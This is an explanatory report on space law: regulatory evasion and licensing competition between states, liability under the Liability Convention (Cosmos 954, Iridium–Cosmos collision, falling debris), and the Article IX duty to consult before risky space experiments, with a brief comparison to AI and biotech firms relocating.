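The best-known case of a space company evading its regulator is Swarm Technologies, the California start-up, which wanted to relay data from devices on the ground through a network of very small satellites. In December 2017 the FCC refused permission for the first four. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Don't launch these tiny satellites, the FCC said* (2018), they measured less than four inches on one side, and the agency thought the American tracking network could not follow them reliably, which would make collisions harder to avoid. An Indian rocket put them into orbit anyway on 12 January 2018.

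Swarm admitted what it had done only after the FCC found out, according to the order that settled the case, *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018). The company agreed to pay $900,000 and follow a five-year compliance plan. Commissioner Michael O'Rielly thought the penalty was probably too small to deter anyone, but he expected the bad press to do so (*Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*). Investors do not seem to have minded, as Capurso notes that Swarm raised $25 million soon after the fine, in a funding round that relied on the satellites having flown.

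Swarm had its satellites launched without a licence rather than getting one from a more lenient government, so this was not quite a flag of convenience. Fortune (2018) called it the first company to launch satellites without authorization from any regulator. India supplied the rocket and the launch site, and so became liable for satellites that American officials had judged too risky. Nobody at the launch site stopped the satellites for lack of an American licence. Requiring proof of a licence before loading them onto the rocket would have been enough to prevent the launch.

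The journalist Mark Harris found that the FCC had licensed several satellites smaller than ten centimetres in the previous five years, then refused others that were virtually identical. At least one manufacturer exported his technology to avoid the risk of a refusal, according to ARRL's *IEEE SPECTRUM Report* (2018), the American amateur radio association's summary of Harris's article. This is only one example, but he seems to have left because he could not predict the FCC's decision, rather than because he found its rules too strict.

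### What competing states offer

In 2016, Luxembourg earmarked €200 million to attract space-mining companies. Its 2017 law lets companies own the resources they extract in space, as the United States had done two years earlier. The government also bought a stake in Planetary Resources, an American asteroid-mining company, and lost its money when the company failed in 2018.

Luxembourg's law grants generous ownership rights, but its licensing rules are not especially lenient. An applicant needs a minister's authorization for its mission and must have both its registered office and its central administration in Luxembourg. A registered address alone is not enough, though it would be for many open ship registries. Operating without authorization can lead to prison.

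New Zealand also passed its space law in 2017, largely because of Rocket Lab, a company that began in Auckland and moved its headquarters to California. Officials wanted the business, and the Māhia Peninsula offered a launch site with little air or sea traffic nearby. New Zealand requires a permit for each payload as well as a launch licence, and its rules also cover launches by New Zealanders overseas. The government has also said it will not permit payloads that contribute to nuclear weapons programmes, a restriction with no American counterpart. Rocket Lab still needs an FAA licence for its New Zealand launches, because American law requires one of American companies wherever they launch. Launching from New Zealand therefore gave the company a second regulator. The Federation of American Scientists' *There Are Better Ways to Streamline Satellite Licensing* cites New Zealand as an example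 of comprehensive regulation for the United States to follow.

The closest thing to an open registry in space has involved radio rights. In the late 1980s Tonga claimed sixteen positions in geostationary orbit, far more than it could use. After other operators objected, it kept six and rented them out. In 2020 AST, a Texas company that planned 243 satellites to connect ordinary mobile phones, asked for access to the American market based on a licence from Papua New Guinea.

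A foreign licence offered AST little chance of an easier review. A satellite licensed abroad needs the FCC's approval before it may communicate with ground stations in the United States, and the agency describes the review as nearly identical to the one for American satellites. During AST's review, NASA raised the risk of collisions with its own spacecraft, and in 2024 the FCC itself licensed AST's first commercial satellites. Like port inspection in shipping, this control depends on access to the market. It applies to a communications company that wants American customers, but not to one that digs on the Moon and sells to nobody in the United States.

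There is little evidence that space companies move to states with weak rules. They have moved for money, launch sites and quick decisions. This offers only limited reassurance, because the industry is young, few regulators have refused anyone a licence, and most parties to the treaty have no licensing law to compare for leniency.

### Liability as a reason for caution

A launching state must pay for damage its space object causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault, whereas a flag state does not have to pay for an oil spill merely because the tanker was on its register. A government that welcomes a reckless launch company therefore risks its own money, which is probably the best reason to expect less of a race to the bottom in space than at sea.

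Liability gives a state a reason to supervise companies carefully only to the extent that the state expects to pay. A billion-dollar claim would exceed Tonga's annual economic output. A government that could not pay such a claim in full may give the risk less weight, while it collects licence fees every year.

Insurance gives victims a solvent payer, but it shifts the losses a government is most likely to see onto insurers. Many states also cap what the company owes beyond the insured sum. France, for instance, guarantees operators against claims above about €60 million. A cap should make the government more careful, since it bears the rest, but it makes the company less careful. A government may still offer a low cap to attract business and treat the remaining risk as too remote to worry about.

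Liability is even weaker in orbit, where most private satellites operate. Under the Liability Convention, a state whose satellite damages another country's spacecraft pays only if the damage was its fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible. Fault is hard to prove when the wreckage is hundreds of kilometres up. A state can also license an operator without being a launching state, as the Netherlands said it had done with the New Skies satellites. A lenient state could therefore license companies that buy their launches elsewhere, collect the fees, and argue that the launching states should pay for any damage.

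### Sponsors of convenience

The same problem has arisen on the deep seabed. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company can mine there only with a contract from the International Seabed Authority and the sponsorship of a state. By 2010 Nauru and Tonga, two small Pacific states, were each sponsoring a commercial mining company (American Society of International Law, 2011). They asked the Authority to defer the applications, and Nauru proposed that the Authority seek an advisory opinion on how much a sponsor might have to pay if its company did damage.

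In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), ITLOS's Seabed Disputes Chamber treated the sponsor's duty to ensure compliance as one of due diligence, so a sponsor is not liable merely because its contractor broke the rules. The convention exempts a sponsor from paying for its contractor's failure if the sponsor has adopted suitable laws and enforces them. The duty is stricter for riskier activities, and a sponsor breaches it if it ignores plausible signs of danger because the science is uncertain.

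This was reassuring for Nauru, but the Chamber declined to set a lower standard for poor countries. It held that the general rules on responsibility and liability apply equally to all sponsoring states. Otherwise, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries in poor ones "in the hope of being subjected to less burdensome regulations and controls". The Chamber feared a spread of sponsors "of convenience", a phrase plainly borrowed from shipping.

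The Chamber left one gap. Sponsors have a separate duty to take precautions "according to their capabilities", so this duty may be stricter for a country with more scientific and technical means. A company that wanted to take fewer precautions might therefore still prefer a less capable sponsor. The Chamber narrowed the gap by holding that the duty to use the best environmental practices does not vary with a sponsor's capabilities.

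No tribunal has said anything similar about Article VI. On Cheng's reading no such ruling is needed, because a state answers for its companies' breaches whatever its wealth. Under the due diligence reading, however, a small licensing state could cite the International Law Commission's allowance for limited resources. Capurso wants states to agree on what diligent licensing requires, which would make lax licensing harder to defend.

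An equal standard binds only the states that accept it. In April 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that by then owned the contractors sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, applied for mining rights from the United States, which has never joined the convention. Under the convention, the International Seabed Authority must also approve each contract, a check on lax sponsors that has no equivalent in space.

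### Do AI and biotechnology companies move?

Companies often threaten to leave a jurisdiction but seldom do. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI law then under negotiation. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024 Meta took the smaller step of withholding its new multimodal models from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation, but it did not relocate. Moving would have gained it little, because the EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based.

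Controls on chips and investment have caused more movement than safety rules. Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, after American officials had begun to ask about a Californian fund's investment in it. When Meta agreed to buy the company, China's commerce ministry announced a review of the deal, so the move had not put Manus beyond the reach of Chinese regulators. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives to train an AI model on servers there, because American export rules kept the best chips out of China. Their company did not have to relocate to do this, so a regulator who looked only at where firms were incorporated would have missed it.

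The clearest cases in biotechnology are small. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem-cell scientist, left California for Cambridge in 2001, citing Britain's support for research that the American government would not fund. In 2016 an American company, Rational Vaccines, tested a live herpes vaccine on volunteers in Saint Kitts without approval from the US Food and Drug Administration or an ethics board. Officials in Saint Kitts later said that nobody had asked for their approval either, so the case resembles Swarm's launch more than a flag of convenience. Minicircle, a Texas company, came closer to choosing its regulator when it tested a gene therapy in Próspera, a zone in Honduras with its own business rules.

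Large drug companies have less to gain from such places, because they need approval from regulators in the United States and Europe, who examine how foreign trials were run. As with satellites and ships, regulators in the large markets do much of the checking that the home state neglects. Some writers on AI would extend this approach by certifying whole jurisdictions and closing markets to companies from the rest. But closing a market affects only companies that want to enter it. It would not stop a laboratory accident with a dangerous pathogen, or an AI system that did damage before its developer had tried to sell it.

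## Has any state paid for damage done by a space object?

The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million in 1981, without admitting liability, after a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978. Perry (2025), in *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before*, counts this as the only use of the Liability Convention in more than fifty years. A launching state's duty to pay for damage ought to make it careful about what it allows into orbit, but so far the duty has cost governments very little.

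### How a claim works

Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes launching states liable for damage but gives no procedure for claims. The United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) added a procedure. It covers death, injury, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. Space objects include the rocket and component parts, and a failed launch counts as a launch.

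Liability is absolute for damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, so the claimant has to show only what fell and what harm it did. The launching state can avoid paying only to the extent that it proves gross negligence or intent on the claimant's side caused the damage, and it loses this defence if its own activity broke international law. For damage to a spacecraft in orbit, the claimant must also prove fault.

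One accident can involve both standards. If satellites from two countries collide and wreckage falls on a village in a third, both launching states owe the third country full compensation, whoever caused the collision. The third country can demand the whole sum from either state. The two launching states then divide the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish who was at fault.

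Only states can claim under the convention. If a rocket stage destroys a farmer's barn, his government can claim for him, and if it does not, the state where the barn stood may. He doesn't have to sue in the launching state's courts first, but if he does, no government can pursue a claim under the convention for the same damage while his case is under way. The convention does not cover the launching state's own nationals, or foreigners who are taking part in the operation or are near the launch or recovery site by invitation.

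A claim goes through these steps:

1. The claimant presents it through diplomatic channels within a year of the damage, or of identifying the launching state. It can revise the amount later if the full extent of the damage is not yet known.
2. The two governments have a year to negotiate.
3. If they fail, either can insist on a claims commission. Each appoints one member and they choose the chair together, with the UN Secretary-General available to appoint one if they cannot agree. If one government refuses to appoint a member, the chair decides alone.
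4. The commission publishes a reasoned award, normally within a year. The award binds the parties only if they have agreed that it will. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must "consider in good faith".

A launching state cannot prevent a hearing, but it can refuse to pay afterwards. Pedrazzi considers the settlement procedure the convention's main flaw, because the outcome is not binding and private victims cannot start the process themselves. Publishing the award puts some pressure on a government to pay, since any refusal would be public. No claims commission has ever met, so the procedure is untested.

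### Cosmos 954

Cosmos 954 was a Soviet military satellite with a nuclear reactor. It went into orbit on 18 September 1977 and began to malfunction within weeks. On 24 January 1978 it re-entered the atmosphere over Canada's west coast and broke up, scattering fragments across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan.

The Soviet Union had not warned Canada. According to the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), the Soviet ambassador said later that day that some parts might have come down near the Aleutian Islands and that the reactor's design ensured it would be completely destroyed on re-entry. He offered to send specialists. Canadian officials replied that they urgently needed information about the satellite, which the Soviet Union did not begin to supply until March.

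The Canadian Armed Forces and the country's atomic energy regulator searched the area until October, with a break for the spring thaw. All but two of the fragments they recovered were radioactive, some enough to kill. The United States also sent experts and equipment at an estimated cost of $3 million, which Canada left out of its claim (Schwartz and Berlin, *After the Fall*, 1982).

| Phase of the search in 1978 | Cost to Canada | Amount claimed |
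|---|---|---|
| 24 January to 20 April | C$12,048,239 | C$4,414,349 |
| 21 April to 15 October | C$1,921,905 | C$1,626,826 |
| Total | C$13,970,144 | C$6,041,175 |

Canada claimed less than half of its costs because it left out those it would have had anyway, such as its soldiers' wages. Lee and Sproule (1989), in *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris*, attribute this to a strict interpretation of Article XII of the convention, under which compensation should restore the victim to the condition it would have been in without the damage. Canada presented the claim on 23 January 1979, one day before the first anniversary of the crash.

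Canada's main argument was that the Soviet Union was absolutely liable under the convention. The debris had not injured anyone or hit a building, so Canada argued that radioactive fragments had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use, and that the search had limited the damage. Perry doubts that the convention covers clean-up costs if they are purely economic losses, but accepts that one could see them as the cost of repairing land.

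Canada also relied on Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty and on general international law. It argued that the satellite's entry had violated its sovereignty whether or not it did any harm. Schwartz and Berlin thought this argument extremely weak. A state can be responsible for a breach that damages nobody, but Canada still had to identify a rule that an accidental, harmless fall would breach. The *Trail Smelter* award did not provide one, because it concerned fumes that caused serious injury. Finally, Canada argued that absolute liability for very dangerous activities had become a general principle of law. This argument would have mattered more if the Soviet Union had not been a party to the convention.

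Canada and the Soviet Union met three times in 1980 and signed a protocol in Moscow on 2 April 1981. The Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million "in full and final settlement of all matters connected with the disintegration" of the satellite. The protocol's three short articles do not mention liability or the convention. The payment was just under half of Canada's claim and about a fifth of what Canada had spent. Lee and Sproule think it is an oversimplification to conclude from this that the convention gives victims too little. They write that earlier lump-sum settlements, the question of how long to keep negotiating, and politics also influenced the settlement.

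*Autonomizing Outer Space* (Li, 2025) treats the case as evidence that the convention works, because the two sides did not have to argue about fault and could concentrate on the amount. This is probably right, but the case was unusually easy, since Soviet officials had acknowledged that the debris came from their satellite and one fragment had Cyrillic writing on it. Canada still waited more than three years to be paid.

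In 1992 the UN General Assembly adopted principles on nuclear power sources in space, under which compensation under the convention includes documented expenses for "search, recovery and clean-up operations". The principles are not binding, but Pedrazzi considers this provision very important for interpreting the convention. Because the principles cover only nuclear power sources, a state that collects ordinary debris may still have to argue that the convention entitles it to recover its costs.

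### Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251

On 10 February 2009 a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, collided with Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian military satellite, over northern Siberia. It was the first collision between two intact satellites and left thousands of pieces of debris in orbit.

Cosmos 2251 had one launching state, Russia, which launched it from its own territory in 1993. Iridium 33 had at least two, Russia and Kazakhstan, because a Russian rocket launched it from Baikonur in Kazakhstan in 1997. An American company bought that launch, so the United States was also a launching state if the company's purchase counts as the government's. The fault rule applies when the space object of one launching state damages that of "another launching State". If the United States had claimed for Iridium 33, Russia could have replied that it was a launching state of both satellites.

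The harder question was who was at fault. In *Expert* (2009), a Phys.org article on the collision, Frans von der Dunk said the key question would be what "fault" means when two spacecraft simply collide. The convention does not define the word, and Li notes that many scholars criticize the convention for setting no standard of care.

The United States could have argued that Russia should not have left a dead satellite in a busy orbit. According to The Space Review, an online magazine, Russia said that international law did not oblige it to dispose of the satellite. The guidelines on limiting debris that the UN endorsed in 2007 were voluntary and came fourteen years after the launch.

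Russia in turn blamed Iridium, whose satellite could manoeuvre while Cosmos 2251 could not. Iridium argued that it had no duty to move its satellite even if it had known a collision was coming. That is hard to defend, since avoiding a known collision seems the least a careful operator should do. Iridium had a better argument on the facts. A public forecast had predicted that the satellites would miss each other by nearly 600 metres, and operators received many such warnings. Moving its satellites every time would have used up their fuel.

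No state pursued a claim, according to LiveLaw's *Liability Without Accountability*, and the one-year limit expired in February 2010. Russia had little to claim for, since its satellite no longer worked. The United States had lost a working satellite, but it would have had to prove fault with no agreed standard for what counts as fault. It also had many dead satellites in orbit, so if a commission had decided that leaving one there was negligent, later claimants could have used the decision against it.

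If a fragment of the debris destroys a third country's satellite, that country could still bring a claim, arguing that both launching states were at fault. It would first have to show which collision the fragment came from. Kerr, in *Liability for space debris collisions and the Kessler Syndrome (part 1)*, points out that the convention does not define "caused by" and that nobody has settled whether a fragment is still part of the original space object. Pedrazzi thinks the convention covers debris. Investigators can sometimes trace a fragment, as they did in 1996 when a piece of a European Ariane rocket hit the French satellite Cerise. But Ariane rockets fly from French Guiana, so France would have been claiming for damage done by an object it had helped to launch.

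### Debris on houses and farms

In March 2024 a piece of metal weighing about 700 grams went through the roof of a family's house in Naples, Florida. It came from a pallet of used batteries that NASA had discarded from the International Space Station three years earlier, expecting the pallet to burn up completely. The family asked NASA for more than $80,000.

The family could not use the Liability Convention against their own government. Perry describes two ways they could seek compensation under American law. They could sue the federal government under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but they would have to prove that NASA's employees were negligent, and would still lose if a court decided that discarding the pallet was a matter of official discretion. NASA can also pay claims for which it isn't legally liable, but normally no more than $25,000 each. If the same piece had hit a house in Cuba,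 the United States would have been absolutely liable. The family's lawyer asked NASA to treat them no worse than it would have had to treat foreigners.

Private launches have since dropped debris on several other countries. In January 2025 SpaceX's Starship rocket broke up on a test flight from Texas and scattered pieces over the Turks and Caicos Islands. The FAA received one report of a damaged car. The islands are a British territory, so Britain could have claimed compensation from the United States. Instead it tried to reduce the risk from later flights, asking the American government in May to consider changing the rocket's path or delaying the next launch.

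In February 2025 the upper stage of a SpaceX Falcon 9 made an uncontrolled re-entry over Poland, and pressure tanks landed near Poznań. Nobody was hurt. The Polish government dismissed the head of its space agency the following month, after criticism of how the agency had handled the warning. A year earlier, part of a SpaceX capsule landed on a farm in Saskatchewan, and company employees came to collect it. Governments and companies can deal with such incidents without a formal claim. Perry still counted one claim under the convention in December 2025.

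Another Starship exploded on a test stand in Texas in June 2025, close to the Mexican border. President Claudia Sheinbaum said Mexico was considering legal action over debris and contamination on its side. The convention covers attempted launches, but it is doubtful that a ground test counts as one. If the convention does not apply, Mexico, like the country downstream from the chemical plant described earlier, would have to show that the American government had not taken enough care.

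### Who bears the cost

Perry thinks making the launching state pay for damage by private companies is good for victims, because governments have the most money, but bad for deterrence, because the company responsible owes nothing under international law. Laws like Britain's correct this by letting the government recover the money from the operator. Perry lists seven other countries with such laws, including Austria, Belgium, South Korea and Sweden.

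In the United States, a launch company must insure against the "maximum probable loss" to other people, which the FAA calculates for each licence, up to $500 million. The government pays claims above the insured sum up to a further limit, if Congress votes the money. Congress created this arrangement in 1988 and has repeatedly extended it. If the FAA set the figure at $200 million and a rocket then did $700 million of damage abroad, the insurer would pay the first $200 million and the government would pay the rest. The companies involved in a launch must also waive claims against one another, so a satellite owner generally cannot sue the rocket company for destroying its satellite.

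The compulsory insurance protects the American government mainly during the launch, because it only has to last about a month after a satellite separates from its rocket. If the satellite falls on another country ten years later, the policy will have expired, and the government may have to pay the victims.

### Why there are so few claims

Most falling debris does no damage. Schwartz and Berlin cite a newspaper's count of at least 45 cases before July 1979 in which one country's space debris was found in another. The only known casualty was a Cuban cow. When the American space station Skylab came down over Australia in July 1979, NASA's general counsel promised to pay anyone who could prove damage from it, but Australia never submitted a claim. Governments have therefore had little reason to use the convention, and it is unclear from their record whether a launching state would pay after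 a disaster that killed hundreds of people.

The record is also poor evidence that liability makes states careful. The Soviet Union paid little for Cosmos 954 compared with what a nuclear-powered satellite must have cost. It did redesign these satellites, and when it resumed launching them in 1980, a year before the settlement, the reactor's core could separate and burn up on its own. Canada's claim was already pending, so the prospect of paying may have contributed to the change, but so may the embarrassment of having dropped radioactive metal on another country.

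A government can put more pressure on a private launch company through its licence than through compensation for a damaged car. The FAA grounded Starship after the January accident, then allowed the next flight about six weeks later, before the investigation had finished. That rocket also broke up.

Liability is easiest to prove for damage on the ground, but the claimant must still identify the launching state. In December 2024 a metal ring about 2.5 metres across and weighing some 500 kilograms fell on a village in Kenya. The Kenya Space Agency concluded that it came from a rocket but did not determine whose. Absolute liability does not help a claimant that does not know which state to claim from, although the one-year limit on claims normally begins only when it could reasonably have identified that state.

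For damage in orbit, the claimant must also prove fault. The best evidence is usually tracking data and records of the operator's decisions, which belong to companies and armed forces that may not want to release them. A claims commission can set its own procedure, but the convention gives it no power to make anyone hand over documents.

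## Do states consult others before risky space experiments?

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to consult others before they begin a potentially harmful activity, whereas compensation comes after the damage. Diplomats wrote this duty with two American projects of the early 1960s in mind: the explosion of nuclear weapons above the atmosphere and the placing of a belt of copper needles in orbit.

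### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear weapon of about 1.4 megatons about 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific. The test, Starfish Prime, created a belt of radiation around the Earth. According to *The Man-Made Radiation Belts* (Hess 1963), this was expected, because three American explosions over the South Atlantic in 1958 had created smaller belts.

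A nuclear explosion leaves unstable fragments of uranium nuclei that emit fast electrons, and the Earth's magnetic field traps many of these electrons. A trapped electron circles a magnetic field line, bounces back and forth along it about once a second, and drifts around the planet in about an hour. The electrons from Starfish Prime therefore spread into a thick layer around the Earth within hours.

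In the densest part of this blanket, about a billion electrons crossed each square centimetre every second. At that rate, solar cells like those on Ariel, a joint British and American satellite, would have become too weak to power it after about three hours. Ariel spent only a small part of each day there, and it stopped sending data after about a week. Two American satellites, TRAAC and Transit 4B, stopped within about a month.

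*The STARFISH Exo-atmospheric, High-altitude Nuclear Weapons Test* (Stassinopoulos, 2015) counts seven satellites lost within months of the explosion, mostly to solar cell damage, and names Telstar as the first. But according to *Starfish Prime* (2022), Telstar, launched the day after the explosion, lasted until November, so the satellite Ariel must have failed before it.

Scientists had argued about the test in advance. According to Time, the British radio astronomer Martin Ryle thought its effects were likely to be irreversible, while his compatriot Fred Hoyle expected the natural radiation belt to repair itself. James Van Allen, the American who had discovered the natural belts, looked forward to "a magnificent experiment". Time's accounts differ on what he expected to happen. In one article, the magazine reported that he and other American scientists had predicted that any added radiation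 near the Earth would dissipate in a few days. In another, quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Brief Danger*, it reported that he had predicted a belt of dangerous radiation.

Critics also complained that the United States had not consulted scientists abroad. President Kennedy responded by having a group of American scientists review the possible effects, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Criticism of High Altitude Bomb Tests Answered* (1962). The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1962) shows that on 20 June he and his advisers agreed to carry out two high-altitude tests.

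The critics were wrong about the natural belt. Hess reports that the only measurable change in its protons was a modest one at low altitude. The forecast that the new radiation would vanish in days was much further off. Electrons in the inner part of the belt lasted about a year on average, and Stassinopoulos describes satellite measurements of their decay that continued until December 1968. Even after the explosion, experts disagreed about how long the new belt would last. One told reporters that summer that it might be months or five years, according to a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. In October 1963 the physicist Carl McIlwain expected effects for two or three decades, according to UC San Diego's *Carl E. McIlwain comments on nuclear test ban* (1963).

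The best-known objections concerned the natural radiation belt, but most of the harm was to the solar cells of working satellites. Wider consultation might have helped, since British scientists had instruments on Ariel and good reason to ask what would happen to its power supply.

### Project West Ford

The US military relied on the ionosphere for long-distance radio. This layer of the upper atmosphere reflects signals, but solar storms and nuclear explosions can disturb it. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory proposed an artificial reflector, a thin belt of copper needles around the Earth. Each needle was about 1.8 centimetres long, half the wavelength of the signals it was to reflect. Baker (1987) gives their number as 350 million in *Protection of the Outer Space Environment*, and other accounts put it higher.

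Astronomers feared that the needles would interfere with optical and radio telescopes. In August 1961 the International Astronomical Union resolved that no group had the right to change the Earth's environment significantly without full international study and agreement. It was especially concerned that a barely detectable belt could become disastrous if governments kept adding to it. The American government had asked its own scientists to review the plan, and they expected no harm. The White House also promised not to plan more belts until it had evaluated the first.

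An attempt in October 1961 failed because the needles did not disperse. The launch of 9 May 1963 succeeded, and engineers used the belt to send digitized speech from California to Massachusetts. The signal weakened as the needles spread out. Astronomers found the belt very faint, and it did not noticeably harm their observations. That result supports the American forecast for one thin belt but doesn't resolve the astronomers' concern about denser ones. The United States never launched a denser belt, partly because communications satellites had made the idea unnecessary.

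American diplomats had told other governments that sunlight pressure would bring the needles down in about three years, according to Akarinohon's *Westford 2*, a copy of an encyclopaedia article. Most of the separate needles came down within a few years. But some had stuck together, probably because bare copper surfaces can weld to each other in a vacuum. Sunlight has much less effect on a heavy clump than on a single needle. One clump was circling the Earth every 166 minutes, which puts it about 3,600 kilometres up on average, according to orbital data dated 3 July 2026 on KeepTrack's satellite-tracking page *Westford Needles*.

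### From agreement to consultation

On 6 June 1962, the Soviet Union proposed requiring "prior discussion and agreement" with other countries before any measure that might hinder their peaceful use of space. The proposal was part of the draft declaration that would have kept companies out of space. Baker's study of the UN records shows that Soviet-bloc delegates had both West Ford and high-altitude nuclear explosions in mind. The Starfish Prime nuclear test was still only planned and took place a month later.

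Western delegates replied that the Soviet proposal to require agreement would give every country a veto. The French delegate thought governments would use scientific pretexts to delay one another's programmes. Czechoslovakia's delegate defended the rule as a limit on each state's freedom that protected the freedom of the others. The Soviet Union did not follow its own proposal. That October and November it carried out three high-altitude nuclear explosions, which also filled parts of Earth's magnetic field with electrons.

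The Americans preferred review by scientists. In 1962 the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, had set up a consultative group to examine the potentially harmful effects of space experiments. The American delegate argued that consulting this group would work better than the Soviet rule. The United States also wanted each state to decide for itself whether its experiment was risky enough to require consultation.

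Nine days after the West Ford launch of 1963, the Soviet Union told the UN that the Americans had disregarded the dangers and that its own draft would have required the consent of everyone concerned. In June, after the needles had been in orbit for four weeks, the United States answered that it had gone ahead only when "fully confident" that they would not harm other space activities, and that it would welcome the COSPAR group's comments.

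A British suggestion that spring outlined a compromise, with one sentence on due regard for other states' interests and another on consultation. The Declaration of Legal Principles of December 1963 followed this outline. The Soviet Union dropped its demand for agreement, and the declaration used the American test of whether the planning state has "reason to believe" that there will be harmful interference. The Soviet concession was probably easier because a treaty of August 1963 had banned all nuclear explosions in space.

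Most delegations regarded the COSPAR group as the obvious place to consult, but the Declaration does not name it because they thought a statement of general principles should not fix one method "for all time". Canada's delegate pointed out that a state would have no specific duty to consult about an experiment that altered the Earth's own environment, though he expected any government to do so anyway. Peru's delegate noted that no international authority could act if consultations failed.

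In 1966 the Soviet draft of the treaty repeated the Declaration's wording with small changes. Japan proposed that a state planning a potentially harmful activity should also notify the UN Secretary-General. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Sixty-Eighth Meeting* (1966), the Soviet delegate, Morozov, refused. He said that the planning state would have to inform the other parties directly, which was quicker, and that his government did not want the Secretary-General to have a role in applying the treaty. The American delegate, Arthur Goldberg, welcomed the Soviet text but warned that "too rigid procedures" might hinder research. Japan's delegate suspected that the space powers did not want to be constrained.

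### What the duty requires

Under Article IX, the state planning the activity decides whether to consult, so Baker calls the standard subjective. The article's wording also allows a stricter reading, because a government can have reason to believe something without admitting it. If its engineers had calculated that a test would scatter fragments across the path of another country's space station, it would have reason to believe the test would interfere with the station, even if its ministers denied it.

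No court can apply the stricter reading unless the states involved agree. At the same meeting in 1966, France, Britain and the United States wanted a binding way to settle disputes. India and Hungary objected to letting one party take another to the International Court of Justice, and the Soviet Union would accept the court only if all the parties to a dispute consented. The treaty has no binding procedure for settling disputes. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) argue in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* that without enforcement or a way to resolve disputes, the treaty depends on the goodwill of its members.

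Article IX requires consultation only if the expected interference would affect another party's peaceful activities in space. Baker's main objection is that the article protects the users of space but not space itself. In his example, a mining operation disfigures a celestial body and contaminates the space around it, but breaks no rule because others can still mine there.

For private activities, the duty to consult depends in practice on Article VI's duty to authorize them, because a government usually learns what a company plans when it reviews the licence application. A state with no licensing law may have no reason to believe that a launch is dangerous, because nobody has asked the company about its plans.

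Article IX does not define "appropriate international consultations". They could take place between two governments, in COPUOS, or through a scientific body such as COSPAR's group. Morozov thought a state obviously had to tell others what it planned before it could consult them, but Article IX sets no deadline for this and no minimum amount of information. General international law provides a little guidance. In the *Lake Lanoux* arbitration of 1957, over French plans to divert water that flowed into Spain, the tribunal held that France had to consider Spain's interests in good faith but did not need Spain's consent. A government that announced a test an hour beforehand and ignored every reply would not meet that standard.

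Other parties may request consultation, but Lebanon's delegate noted that the draft did not oblige the planning state to agree. Morozov answered that a treaty is binding, so states would have to grant the requests it allows. His answer deserves some weight because his government had drafted the provision, but the final text still says only that a state "may request" consultation. Baker accepts that states must grant these requests, but points out that the obligation has little effect without a time limit, since a state could agree to talk and then launch before the talks took place.

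The planning state may go ahead even if every other government objects, so Dembling and Arons go too far in describing consultation as the way to enforce the rest of Article IX. The objections could still matter legally, because a state that proceeded after others had shown that serious harm was likely would find it hard to claim that it had acted with due regard for their interests.

### Anti-satellite tests

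No state is publicly known to have held a formal consultation under Article IX, though governments may have discussed particular plans privately without mentioning the article. One might most clearly have expected a formal consultation before tests in which states destroyed their own satellites.

| Date | State and target | Approximate altitude | Tracked fragments | Did the state announce its plan? |
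|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | China, Fengyun-1C | 865 km | More than 3,000 | No |
| February 2008 | United States, USA-193 | 250 km | More than 150 | Yes, a week ahead |
| March 2019 | India, Microsat-R | 280 km | More than 100 | No |
| November 2021 | Russia, Cosmos 1408 | 480 km | More than 1,500 | No |

China confirmed its test nearly two weeks later, after other governments had protested. Fragments at that height stay in orbit for decades, and many satellites use the same region, so it is hard to see how China could have lacked reason to believe the test would interfere with others. India chose a low altitude so that the debris would fall quickly, and most of it did, though some pieces stayed in orbit for more than a year. Russia said its debris posed no threat, although the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had sheltered in their return capsules.

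Other states could make little use of their right to request consultation in these cases, because it concerns activities that a state has "planned". If a country keeps its test secret, other states cannot request consultation beforehand.

The United States behaved differently in 2008, when it shot down a failed spy satellite because, it said, the fuel on board was a danger to people on the ground. It told other governments about the plan in advance and chose a low altitude to limit the debris. An American official said that the operation did not meet the threshold of Article IX but that it was important to keep other countries informed. Other states received the information they needed, but because the United States denied that it had to provide it, the episode is weak evidence of what the treaty requires.

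Governments have since tried to limit the tests themselves. In 2022 the United States gave up destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and that December the UN General Assembly called on other states to do the same. China and Russia voted against the resolution, and India abstained.

### Starlink, bright satellites and mirrors

Interference can also come from ordinary commercial activity. In April 1967 the French delegate to COPUOS was already arguing that states' duty to consider one another's interests should extend to satellite congestion.

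In December 2021, China complained about Starlink satellites that its space station had to avoid in July and October that year. It relied on Article V, under which states must report dangers to astronauts, and asked the Secretary-General to remind states that they are responsible for their companies under Article VI. It did not request consultation under Article IX. Article V suited China's purpose because it provides for reports to the Secretary-General, whom the Soviet Union had kept out of Article IX. The close approaches had also already happened, and Article IX is about planned activities, though China could have asked to consult about SpaceX's future launches.

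The United States replied in January 2022 that neither close approach had met its criteria for an emergency warning, and that it knew of no attempt by China to contact American officials or the company beforehand. China said it had sent emails and received no answer. A simple agreed procedure for consultation could have prevented this disagreement.

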